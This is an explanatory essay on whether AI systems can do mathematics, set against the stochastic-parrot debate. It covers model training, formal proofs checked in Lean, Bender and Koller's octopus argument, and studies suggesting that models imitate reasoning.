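# Why some critics deny that AI can do mathematics, and how that dispute differs from the one over stochastic parrots

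## Language models, proofs and proof checkers

A large language model (model for short) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and is usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and during 2025 mathematicians began to use them on open research questions. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, and in September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP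 problem, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

Some mathematicians and philosophers still deny that AI does mathematics. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians may have to rethink what they want from a proof. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, defines mathematics as a human practice. Neither position depends on finding a mistake in an AI's proof.

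The dispute over whether AI can do mathematics is often confused with an older one over whether a system that learns from text alone can understand anything. In 2021 Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability and without reference to meaning. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) uses the phrase ironically. Whether a model does mathematics is a separate question, and the answer depends on how the model arrives at a proof, what sort of proof it writes, and what a person means by doing mathematics.

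### How a model comes to write a proof

Training begins with a large collection of text, which software splits into tokens (words or parts of words). Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the actual next token, xₜ, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole collection. Each term in the sum is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. This procedure doesn't test whether a sentence is true or an argument valid. In *Thinking Machines*, a review of the field, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) say that this stage, called pretraining, teaches a model to simulate the patterns of reasoning in human texts and is not designed to teach it to reason. Pretraining does give the model a great deal of mathematical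 prose to draw on.

A model trained only to predict ordinary text is not much use for answering questions. The Argument's 2026 column *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The columnist typed "who was the president in 1880", and GPT-2 continued with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. In ordinary text, an answer seldom follows a fragment like that. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on pairs of requests and good responses. To teach it formal proofs, for instance, they pair the statement of a theorem with a correct proof and train the model to predict the proof token by token.

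The next stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model with a score instead of worked answers. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The model writes, say, sixteen attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one, which is 1, and the training procedure then makes the token choices in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Over many problems, the model comes to favour ways of writing that lead to right answers, whether or not anyone ever wrote out such a solution for it to copy. Asperti and colleagues list the usual sources of the score: human preferences between two outputs, test suites for computer programs, and, for formal proofs, software that reports whether the proof succeeded.

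Mathematics suits this method because so many of its answers are easy to check, but checks differ in how much of the work they cover. A program that looks only at final answers accepts an attempt in which two errors happen to cancel, while software that examines every step of a formal proof rejects it. Even the stricter check covers only the finished proof, not the text the model wrote on the way to it.

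The column in The Argument says that a model is no longer a next-word predictor after its later training, because that training produces almost all of its intelligent behaviour. A reader commented that every such model predicts the next token at every stage, and that later training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right that the model generates text one token at a time from a probability distribution, both before and after that training. But after reinforcement learning, the probabilities reflect what earned a high score rather than estimating what a human author would have written next. "It only predicts the next word" therefore fairly describes how the model produces text, but it sets no obvious limit on what that text can be.

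The models behind the recent results are mostly reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so it can use a partial result from the tenth line on the five-hundredth. If a model answers at once, it can do only a fixed amount of computation before the first word of its answer. Writing at length first lets it do far more with the same weights. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a large release of new theorems in October 2026, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The intermediate text can be odd. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes a line from a run of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, in which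 it proposes a "Crazy Ivan" manoeuvre, named after a submarine's sudden turn, for a problem about permutations. Critics and defenders disagree over whether such text is the reasoning that leads to the answer or merely accompanies it.

Language models are usually paired with something that catches their mistakes, and at first that was usually a person. Quanta Magazine reports that in October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA gave ChatGPT a question from 1983 about whether one of Yurii Nesterov's optimisation methods always converges. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained correct parts. Ryu checked each attempt and put the correct parts into the next prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version. Proving the full theorem took a few more days.

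Software can now do much of what Ryu did. A program collects many attempts from the model, runs each through a checker and returns the error messages for another try. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the model explores and conjectures, and Lean, the checker that figures most in this dispute, verifies. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used a group of agents, models that act in steps and use tools. According to the company's timings, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents reached a solution about 88 hours after the first launch, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

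How much a human mathematician contributes varies widely. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises reporting that contrasts the 377 results in OpenAI's October release, most of which each came from a single prompt, with the Riemann proof, which took months of expert guidance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls that proof amazing and argues that current AI could not have found it alone. He may well be right, but his argument does not apply to a theorem that came from one prompt.

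### Informal and formal proofs

Mathematicians nearly always write informal proofs, which use ordinary mathematical prose and leave out steps that expert readers would find routine. For example, any reader who remembers school algebra will accept this proof that the sum of two even numbers is even: *Two even numbers have the form 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), which is even.*

A formal proof leaves nothing for the reader to supply. Every step follows explicitly from stated axioms and rules, or from results that already have formal proofs. Take "x is even" to mean "there is an integer k with x = 2k". The same argument then runs:

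1. m is even. (Assumption)
2. n is even. (Assumption)
3. m = 2a for some integer a. (Line 1, definition of "even")
4. n = 2b for some integer b. (Line 2, definition of "even")
5. m + n = 2a + 2b. (Lines 3 and 4, substitution)
6. 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). (Distributive law)
7. m + n = 2(a + b). (Lines 5 and 6)
8. a + b is an integer. (The sum of two integers is an integer)
9. There is an integer c with m + n = 2c. (Lines 7 and 8, with c = a + b)
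10. m + n is even. (Line 9, definition of "even")

One sentence has become ten lines, and a stricter system would break some of these up further. The extra length lets a program compare each line with the rule beside it and accept or reject it, without any notion of what a number is. Asperti and colleagues warn that the two kinds of proof differ more than people tend to appreciate, and that careful prose does little to reduce the difference. Turning an informal statement or proof into a formal one is called formalisation, and for most of the subject's history it was slow work for specialists.

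A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs, used by people and now by models. The user states a theorem in the assistant's language, then enters commands called tactics. The assistant applies each legitimate tactic, rejects any other, and displays what remains to be proved. In the example above, the user would first unpack the two assumptions to get a and b, and the assistant would display the goal of finding an integer c with m + n = 2c. The user would offer a + b, which would reduce the goal to the equation 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and then cite the distributive law to finish the proof. A small component called the kernel checks the completed proof and determines whether it is accepted. Lean began in 2013, according to *Breaking the Cycle of Uncertainty* by its creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025). It has a large shared library, Mathlib, so users can cite results such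 as the distributive law without proving them again.

A proof assistant follows fixed rules, whereas a language model produces text that is probably good. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes the reliability of proof assistants to symbolic representations that the software continually checks against logical rules, rather than to conceptual understanding. An unreliable model can therefore produce a sound proof when paired with a proof assistant, because bad attempts fail the check. In January 2026, Asperti and colleagues described formal proof as far more brittle for models than writing code. Ten months later, however, the Riemann hypothesis had a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for human readers.

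### Four meanings of "do mathematics"

People who argue over whether AI does mathematics often have different achievements in mind, and a person can credit AI with one but not another.

The least demanding standard for doing mathematics is producing correct proofs. The evidence that AI meets it is about as good as evidence gets. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who know the software best, certified both the statement and the proof. A critic who still denies that AI meets the standard has to dispute whether its output is a proof, not whether it is correct. De Toffoli and Duede do this when they say that proofs have served to justify belief because mathematicians could grasp and share them. According to this objection from justification, a model's proof does not give the kind of justification that mathematics requires, however reliable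 the model is.

A student can produce a correct proof without reasoning, by copying it out of a textbook. Asperti and colleagues pose a precise version of the question of whether models reason, asking whether the network keeps and updates an internal record of what it has assumed, what it has shown and what remains to be shown, or emulates such a record through surface patterns in text. According to the objection from process, models do not reason, and this can be true even if every theorem they prove is true.

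Understanding a proof takes more than following each step, because a person can do that and still not see why the theorem holds. Whether a model understands depends partly on what understanding is, and philosophers have not agreed on that. An essay in Boston Review compares several accounts. On one, understanding means having the abilities needed to reason successfully, and today's models have a strong claim to it. On another, understanding is a relation between an agent and a part of mathematics that typically involves unification, abstraction and visualisation, and it is harder to assess whether models have it. People who apply the stochastic-parrot argument to proofs deny that models have this understanding.

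Mathematics is also something that people do together. *Mathematical understanding*, a chapter on the philosophy of the subject, opens with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that mathematicians succeed when their work enables people to think more clearly about mathematics. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further, arguing that even a perfectly sound AI proof has value only insofar as it contributes to the shared activity of mathematicians. The objection from understanding belongs with this view. It concerns whether people understand a proof, so it would still apply if a model fully understood its own proof but no person did.

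A model that understood nothing could still pass this test. Quanta Magazine describes how Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues gave a special case of a problem in algebraic geometry to a system built on Google's Gemini. Vakil said the system's proof revealed a structure that had not been obvious, which helped them see how the general argument should go. That looks very much like a contribution to the shared activity. *Navigating the AI crisis* holds that mathematics is a human practice by definition. No theorem from an AI could satisfy someone who accepts that view, so the disagreement is over a definition.

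## The stochastic-parrot argument: fluent text without understanding

The argument behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" was published a year before the phrase. It grew out of a long Twitter discussion in 2018 (recounted in the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*) about whether a system can learn what language means from text alone. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, set out their side in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) in 2020. They objected to claims by researchers and journalists that models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 "understand" language. They argued that a system that learns only from text has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets.

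### Form, meaning and understanding

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They use "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language. Formally, this is a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. Each pair (e, i) in M consists of an expression e and an intent i that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding e means recovering i from it. When someone in a stuffy room says "Open the window!", the form is a string of sounds, the intent concerns a particular window, and a listener who opens that window has understood the sentence.

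Bender and Koller also distinguish intent from conventional meaning, which stays constant whenever anyone uses the expression. A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, links expressions to their conventional meanings. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent, and the listener works back from it using what they know about the speaker and the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller don't choose a theory of conventional meaning and require only that it have an interpretation, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world. They add that intents can concern abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems, so their account leaves room for intents about numbers.

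A language model's training data contain only expressions, while M and C pair expressions with things of another kind. So, they argue, the data hold too little signal for a learner to find either relation. They compare the model to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, an image they take from Stevan Harnad's work on the "symbol grounding problem". They don't accept children as a counterexample, because children learn words by attending to the same thing as an adult who is talking about it. Dutch children don't pick up German by watching German television.

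The weak point in the argument is the step from "the data contain only form" to "form is not enough". People often infer facts that their data don't state directly. Astronomers, for example, worked out the mass of Jupiter without weighing it. Bender and Koller describe text as a projection of people's intents into words, so text carries some trace of those intents. They think reconstructing the intents from it is hopeless, and they use a story to persuade readers of this.

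### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and write to each other over an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately, and it notices which words appear in similar contexts. It still couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects if given the word. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

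O manages small talk, because chat about daily life serves mostly a social purpose and the replies only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it has seen B answer similar messages about mangos and nails, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied with this reply, but if so, Bender and Koller say, she has supplied all of its meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. O fails at this task because it requires connecting words with real objects.

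Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the plea for help with the bear, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" When they used a more elaborate prompt, it advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store.

The octopus thought experiment has a well-known forerunner. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a library of Chinese books and a set of rules. By following the rules, he answers questions in Chinese so well that people outside think he speaks it, yet he understands none of it. Searle assumes that manipulating symbols can produce perfect answers, so no performance could count against his argument. Bender and Koller argue instead that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Evidence can bear on that prediction in a way that it can't bear on Searle's argument.

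Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which is evidence against Bender and Koller's claim. These models were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, surely including a good deal about bears, and most have had further training as well. Bender and Koller anticipated part of this reply, writing that the quantity of form doesn't matter because people keep forming new intents, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. But a system without understanding in their sense might learn procedures instead of memorising responses. A pupil who has learned to carry digits, for example, can do any of infinitely many sums without having memorised the answers. Experiments, rather than a definition of meaning, are needed to find out whether a model can learn such procedures from text.

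### Readers who supply the meaning

Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") took over this argument and gave it its name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper describes a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, by probability and "without any reference to meaning".

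The 2021 paper gives more attention to the reader. When people talk, they rely on common ground and keep updating their picture of what the other person knows and wants. When they read a stranger's text, they form a partial picture of the writer. They do this with text from a language model too, although on this account it is produced without intent or any model of the world or the reader. Bender and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-3's continuation of a prompt about a Russian mercenary group, a detailed career history of the group's leader that reads as if someone had researched him. They argue that the reader supplies the text's coherence.

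Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the tendency to credit chatbots with understanding back to ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question, and Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise it understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he wouldn't see her conversation with it. Bender writes that people have to imagine a mind behind the text to make sense of language, and that they do this by reflex even when no mind is there.

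Most of the 2021 paper concerns other things: the money and energy that large models consume, training data too vast to document, the prejudices that models absorb from it, and the harm done when people mistake a model's output for the words of someone accountable for them. Bender and colleagues also suggest using accountability to tell real communicative intent from the mere steering of output towards a topic, by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, answers for the truth of what it produces. Accountability is a separate requirement from a link to the world. A mathematician who publishes a model's proof can take responsibility for it without changing how the model works.

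### Three plus five

Neither paper deals with mathematical research, but the 2020 paper has an appendix on arithmetic. In it, Bender and Koller treat arithmetic as an external world to which a reader has to connect the words. They prompted GPT-2 five times with "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once continued with a story instead of giving a number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning a language model trained only to predict text.

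That prediction was wrong. In 2020, GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on text prediction alone, could reliably add two-digit numbers when its prompt included a few worked examples. Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026) reports that people laughed at early ChatGPT because it sometimes got 2 + 2 wrong, and that models from Google and OpenAI won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Only GPT-3 tests the claim, though, because the later models did not rely on text prediction alone.

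The failure is odd given Bender and Koller's own argument. Their octopus predicts B's replies with great accuracy, and a good predictor would complete "three plus five equals" with "eight" without knowing what a number is. They could drop the appendix and keep their thesis by saying that correct sums don't require meaning after all.

Bender and Koller had already considered a similar move for translation. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any sentences paired with their translations. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, that would either seem to contradict their conclusion or show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

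Mathematics now presents the same choice on a larger scale. Either models have learned something of what mathematical language means, or a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis without any such knowledge. The second answer is consistent, but it implies that "meaning" accounts for less and less of what competent people do with language. Someone who gives this answer for sums, translation and theorems alike has also moved a long way from the octopus thought experiment, in which the octopus's lack of understanding was bound to show.

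### Unit tests and proof checkers

The passage on computer programs bears more directly on AI-written proofs. Bender and Koller chose Java because a program's meaning is easy to define as the function from inputs to outputs that it computes when run. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and patently unfair. Their point is that the training data lacked the meaning that the test demands.

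Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. A test for a program that reverses words, for instance, might specify that "abc" becomes "cba". Bender and Koller accepted the point and wrote that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such tests, provided that its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. It would then have "partial grounding in addition to the form".

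A proof checker's feedback fits that description at least as well. When Lean's verdict serves as the score in reinforcement learning, the model doesn't have to recognise it as a verdict, because the developer has built that interpretation into the training. The verdict depends on what happens when the kernel checks the proof, just as a Java program's output depends on what happens when a machine runs it, so it isn't just more human writing to imitate. If the model cites the distributive law where it doesn't apply, Lean rejects the step, however often people make the same mistake in writing.

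This holds only when the feedback is used to train the model. A checker that only filters finished attempts doesn't change the model. A model that reads an error message and tries again is an intermediate case, because the message is text but describes an event outside the model. Even then, the feedback can teach the model only how proofs behave in Lean, and nothing about physical objects such as coconuts. Whether it also teaches the model anything about numbers depends on what numbers are.

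Bender and Koller's concession covers more than unit tests. They say their argument does not apply to systems trained on tasks other than text prediction, such as reading-comprehension exercises that spell out how one piece of text bears on another. They also mention records of conversations, with notes on whether each one succeeded, as a source of grounding. The human ratings that developers use to train chatbots look much like such notes, so the 2020 argument, as stated, doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude. A reader commenting on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly says that the 2021 paper's account of models as text predictors was correct for pretraining but no longer applies to models with later training.

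Bender evidently disagrees. In the encyclopedia article she writes that today's chatbots are at a fundamental level "only manipulating linguistic form", and she discusses training on human ratings as an example of the hidden labour behind AI. Her reading is defensible where the ratings come from people, because a rater may supply an answer's meaning, as A did for the octopus, and then reward the answer for sounding good. The kernel's check doesn't depend on fluency or on imagining an author, so a formal proof's correctness doesn't depend on who reads it, though people still have to interpret the final line as a statement about prime numbers.

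Another reply is that models may represent more than which words resemble each other. Bender and Koller granted that a network's internal representations capture these resemblances, but called this a weak reflection of meaning. They said the representations lacked an interpretation and wouldn't help anyone build a catapult. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* cites later research suggesting that some models develop partly coherent representations of their domains. If a model had an internal state that correctly tracked whether a number is even, including for numbers that weren't in its training data, that state would have an interpretation in much the sense Bender and Koller asked for, because one could test it for truth. Whether models have such states when they write proofs is a question for the experiments on how they reason.

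### Whether mathematical symbols need anything outside the rules

The ten-line proof that the sum of two even numbers is even moves from "m is even" to "m = 2a for some integer a", and at the end it makes the reverse move. Someone who can make both moves, and knows when each is legitimate, seems to know what "even" means. Some philosophers hold that the meaning of any expression is its role in inference, that is, what one may infer it from and what one may infer from it. The logician Gerhard Gentzen suggested something similar in the 1930s for logical words such as "and". If this is right, a learner who masters the inferences has learned the meaning, and a large collection of proofs is a good place to learn it.

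Bender and Koller's definition of meaning rules out a relation between form and some deeper layer of form. They argue that such a relation leaves out the conveying of intents. They likewise read Wittgenstein's slogan "meaning is use" as a remark about people using language with one another in the world, not about how words are distributed in a body of text. They have a point about "coconut", because a person who could draw every correct inference about coconuts but couldn't recognise one would be missing something. It is much harder to say what a person who could draw every correct inference about even numbers would be missing about "even".

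Their treatment of Java also weakens their argument here. A Java program that reverses words takes in a string of letters and returns another, so the "something outside language" that gives the program its meaning is just what a rule-following machine does with symbols. If that is enough to give Java code meaning, it should be enough for Lean code too.

Formalists accept this conclusion and apply it to mathematics as a whole. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes David Hilbert's definition of formal proof from about a century ago. The definition has a single rule of inference, by which B follows from A and A ⇒ B, and does not mention what the statements are about. A formalist therefore would not fault a proof for being written "without any reference to meaning", since anyone who checks a proof properly sets meaning aside. Many mathematicians reject formalism. DeMillo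 and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call it a delusion and say that people come to believe a theorem through reading, criticism and use. They object that machine proofs lack a community of readers, so a link between symbols and objects would not satisfy them.

Platonists hold that numbers exist independently of anyone's rules and that "eight" names one of them. They can argue that rules alone don't determine what number words refer to. The standard first-order axioms of arithmetic are also true of structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", so a learner who had only those axioms would not have singled out the ordinary numbers.

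This difficulty is real, but it affects people too. Nobody has seen or touched the number eight, and in 1973 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf asked how people could know anything about such objects if platonism is true. A platonist who thinks that mathematicians refer to numbers, but that models do not, must explain what connects mathematicians to numbers without also connecting models to them. Definitions, proofs and discussion among mathematicians can't be the explanation, because models have all of these in writing.

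Understanding numbers might require some contact with the world outside text. Children learn number words by counting things, and in one of Bender and Koller's tests a system must say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. A system that proved theorems about integers but couldn't count dogs would lack part of what people mean by "number". This is a real gap for a model trained on text alone, but many current models also learn from images together with text, a research direction Bender and Koller called exciting. In any case, the gap concerns the use of arithmetic in the world, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't depend on that. The argument that meaning can't be learned from form alone is therefore weaker for pure mathematics than for almost any other subject.

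### What Bender and Mitchell say now

The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the parrot an increasingly contested analogy and notes that Bender and Mitchell have both published updates this year. Bender has not given up the original argument. She went through her octopus thought experiment again in a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026). In May, answering questions about the phrase "stochastic parrot", she said that it describes what language models are and is not an empirical hypothesis, so no result can disprove it.

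This is partly right, because the phrase describes how a model produces text, and a theorem doesn't change how the model produced it. But parts of the description can still be inaccurate. "Haphazardly" doesn't suit a proof that Lean has checked line by line. Whether models recombine sequences from their training data depends on how long the sequences are. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes one of the 2021 authors, who explains that models are not built to repeat text verbatim and that they parrot smaller spans. If the spans are short enough, people do the same whenever they write with words they already know. The remaining part, "without any reference to meaning", depends on how meaning is defined. Bender is right that no theorem could refute her on this part, but she has also moved from her 2020 position, that a model would eventually fail, to one much closer to Searle's.

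Bender has also made claims that can be tested against results. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* reports her view that these systems don't reason or create. She is more careful in the encyclopedia article, where she offers an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that models reason. Under this hypothesis, they output likely words and the people testing them interpret this as reasoning.

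The remark about chance makes some sense for a model that has only learned to predict text, because its training favours likely continuations whether or not they are true. It doesn't make sense for a model whose training scored it on correct answers, and chance can't explain 17 million lines that a proof checker accepts.

In March 2026, Mitchell published a post whose title denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she distinguishes language models from whole "AI systems", which she says don't count as parrots. She also defends the phrase as a guard against "anthropomorphic traps", in which people see something human-like in a system's output and draw conclusions about the mechanism behind it. Salvaggio, who has often used the parrot image himself, writes in *on flocks* that he is "stepping back" from it when he describes systems of several agents.

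Mitchell's distinction applies well to mathematics, because the best-known results came from models working with proof checkers and other tools, and often with people. Someone who accepts it can say that the whole system proved the theorem while the model inside it remained a stochastic parrot. But that doesn't settle who or what thought of the proof. A proof checker's kernel can reject a bad argument but can't suggest a better one, so the ideas in the Riemann proof came from Claude and the mathematician who guided it.

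## The objection that models imitate reasoning

Even if the ideas in a proof came from a model, the model may not have reached them by reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A teacher who marks only answers would need to set another fraction to discover that the pupil's method is unsound. Critics who make this objection suspect that language models also reach correct answers by unsound methods, though far more effective ones.

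Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrot paper), summed up the evidence for Quanta Magazine in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* She accepts that reasoning models give better answers than earlier models. But the text they write before answering doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside them, and some of it can be removed without making the answers worse. Her group found that reasoning models could do well on visual analogy puzzles through surface-level shortcuts.

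Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well close to their training examples and poorly further away. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has worked out the objection in the most detail. He accepts the results, and when Quanta Magazine asked him about the disproof of Erdős's conjecture he said, "We are in wondrous times." But he disputes the usual explanation of them. The explanation matters in practice because a method that works for the wrong reason can fail without warning on the next problem.

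### Approximate retrieval

According to Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model's output therefore resembles the text it learned from without matching it. He calls this approximate retrieval. It would explain why models produce both new ideas and false statements, since both come from mixing remembered material. He now places the process "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. On this account, a chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory. It helps by making the right continuation more likely, even if it doesn't state a valid argument.

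Kambhampati compares testing a model to interviewing a job candidate. The question "Why are manhole covers round?" may once have shown how a candidate thinks, but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. This problem is greater with models, which are trained on more of these lists than any person has studied.

Retrieval depends on cues, so a model that relies on it should do worse when a problem's familiar wording is replaced but its logic stays the same. Kambhampati's group tested this with Blocks World, a standard planning task in which a program rearranges stacked blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems. When the group renamed the actions and objects, GPT-4's accuracy "plummeted", but ordinary planning programs were unaffected.

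*Position* (2025), by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The model has to make object c "crave" object a, and its plan is to feast d from c, succumb d, attack c and overcome c from a. In the original terms, the plan is to lift block d off block c, put d down, pick up c and stack it on a.

The renamed words would confuse people too, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show whether a model is retrieving or reasoning. The size of the drop is better evidence, and the drop has shrunk. Later in 2024, Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved about half of the renamed problems and nearly all of the originals. Familiar wording therefore still helped a great deal.

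The hypothesis that models rely on approximate retrieval also becomes harder to test as the retrieved patterns become more abstract. If retrieval includes recalling a general strategy and adapting it to a new problem, mathematicians routinely do it too. The hypothesis has empirical content only if it can be used to predict where a model will fail.

Kambhampati also worries that someone who keeps prompting a model until its answer looks right may be steering it, much as questioners unconsciously signaled answers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums. The worry is fair for Ryu's work on Nesterov's method, because he picked out the correct parts of each failed proof, but it doesn't apply to a theorem that came from one prompt. Kambhampati recommends pairing a model with a separate program that checks its guesses. Systems that combine a model with Lean use this design.

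### Changing the numbers and the size

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could still solve school arithmetic problems when the details changed. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of test questions, turned the names and numbers into variables, and generated 50 versions of each. A solver that follows the logic should do about equally well on every version.

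They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and found that scores varied between versions of the same problems. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the range, as one would expect if some of those problems had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o, however, did only negligibly worse on the new versions than on the originals.

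Another experiment added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Oliver has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Clauses like this cut performance by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably copying reasoning steps from their training data.

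Children make similar mistakes. In a well-known French experiment, pupils worked out the age of a ship's captain from the numbers of sheep and goats on board. The comparison doesn't answer the objection, because teachers take such answers as a sign that pupils are calculating without thinking about the problem. It was reasonable to infer from these mistakes that the models of 2024 were imitating reasoning, but no one seems to have published the same test on the models of 2026.

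*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, varied the size of puzzles instead of their wording. The researchers compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's V3. The direct models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

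One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves those n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves therefore satisfies M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

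The reply *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author thanks Claude Opus for most of the writing, objected that the longest answers ran into output limits and that some puzzles had no solution. It also argued that a good test should distinguish "reasoning from typing" and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a long Tower of Hanoi solution applies one simple rule over and over.

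The reply accounts for failures on the largest Hanoi puzzles, but output length can't explain every failure. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. They suggested that the web has few examples of river crossings of that size. If models rely on approximate retrieval, we would expect them to fail on such puzzles.

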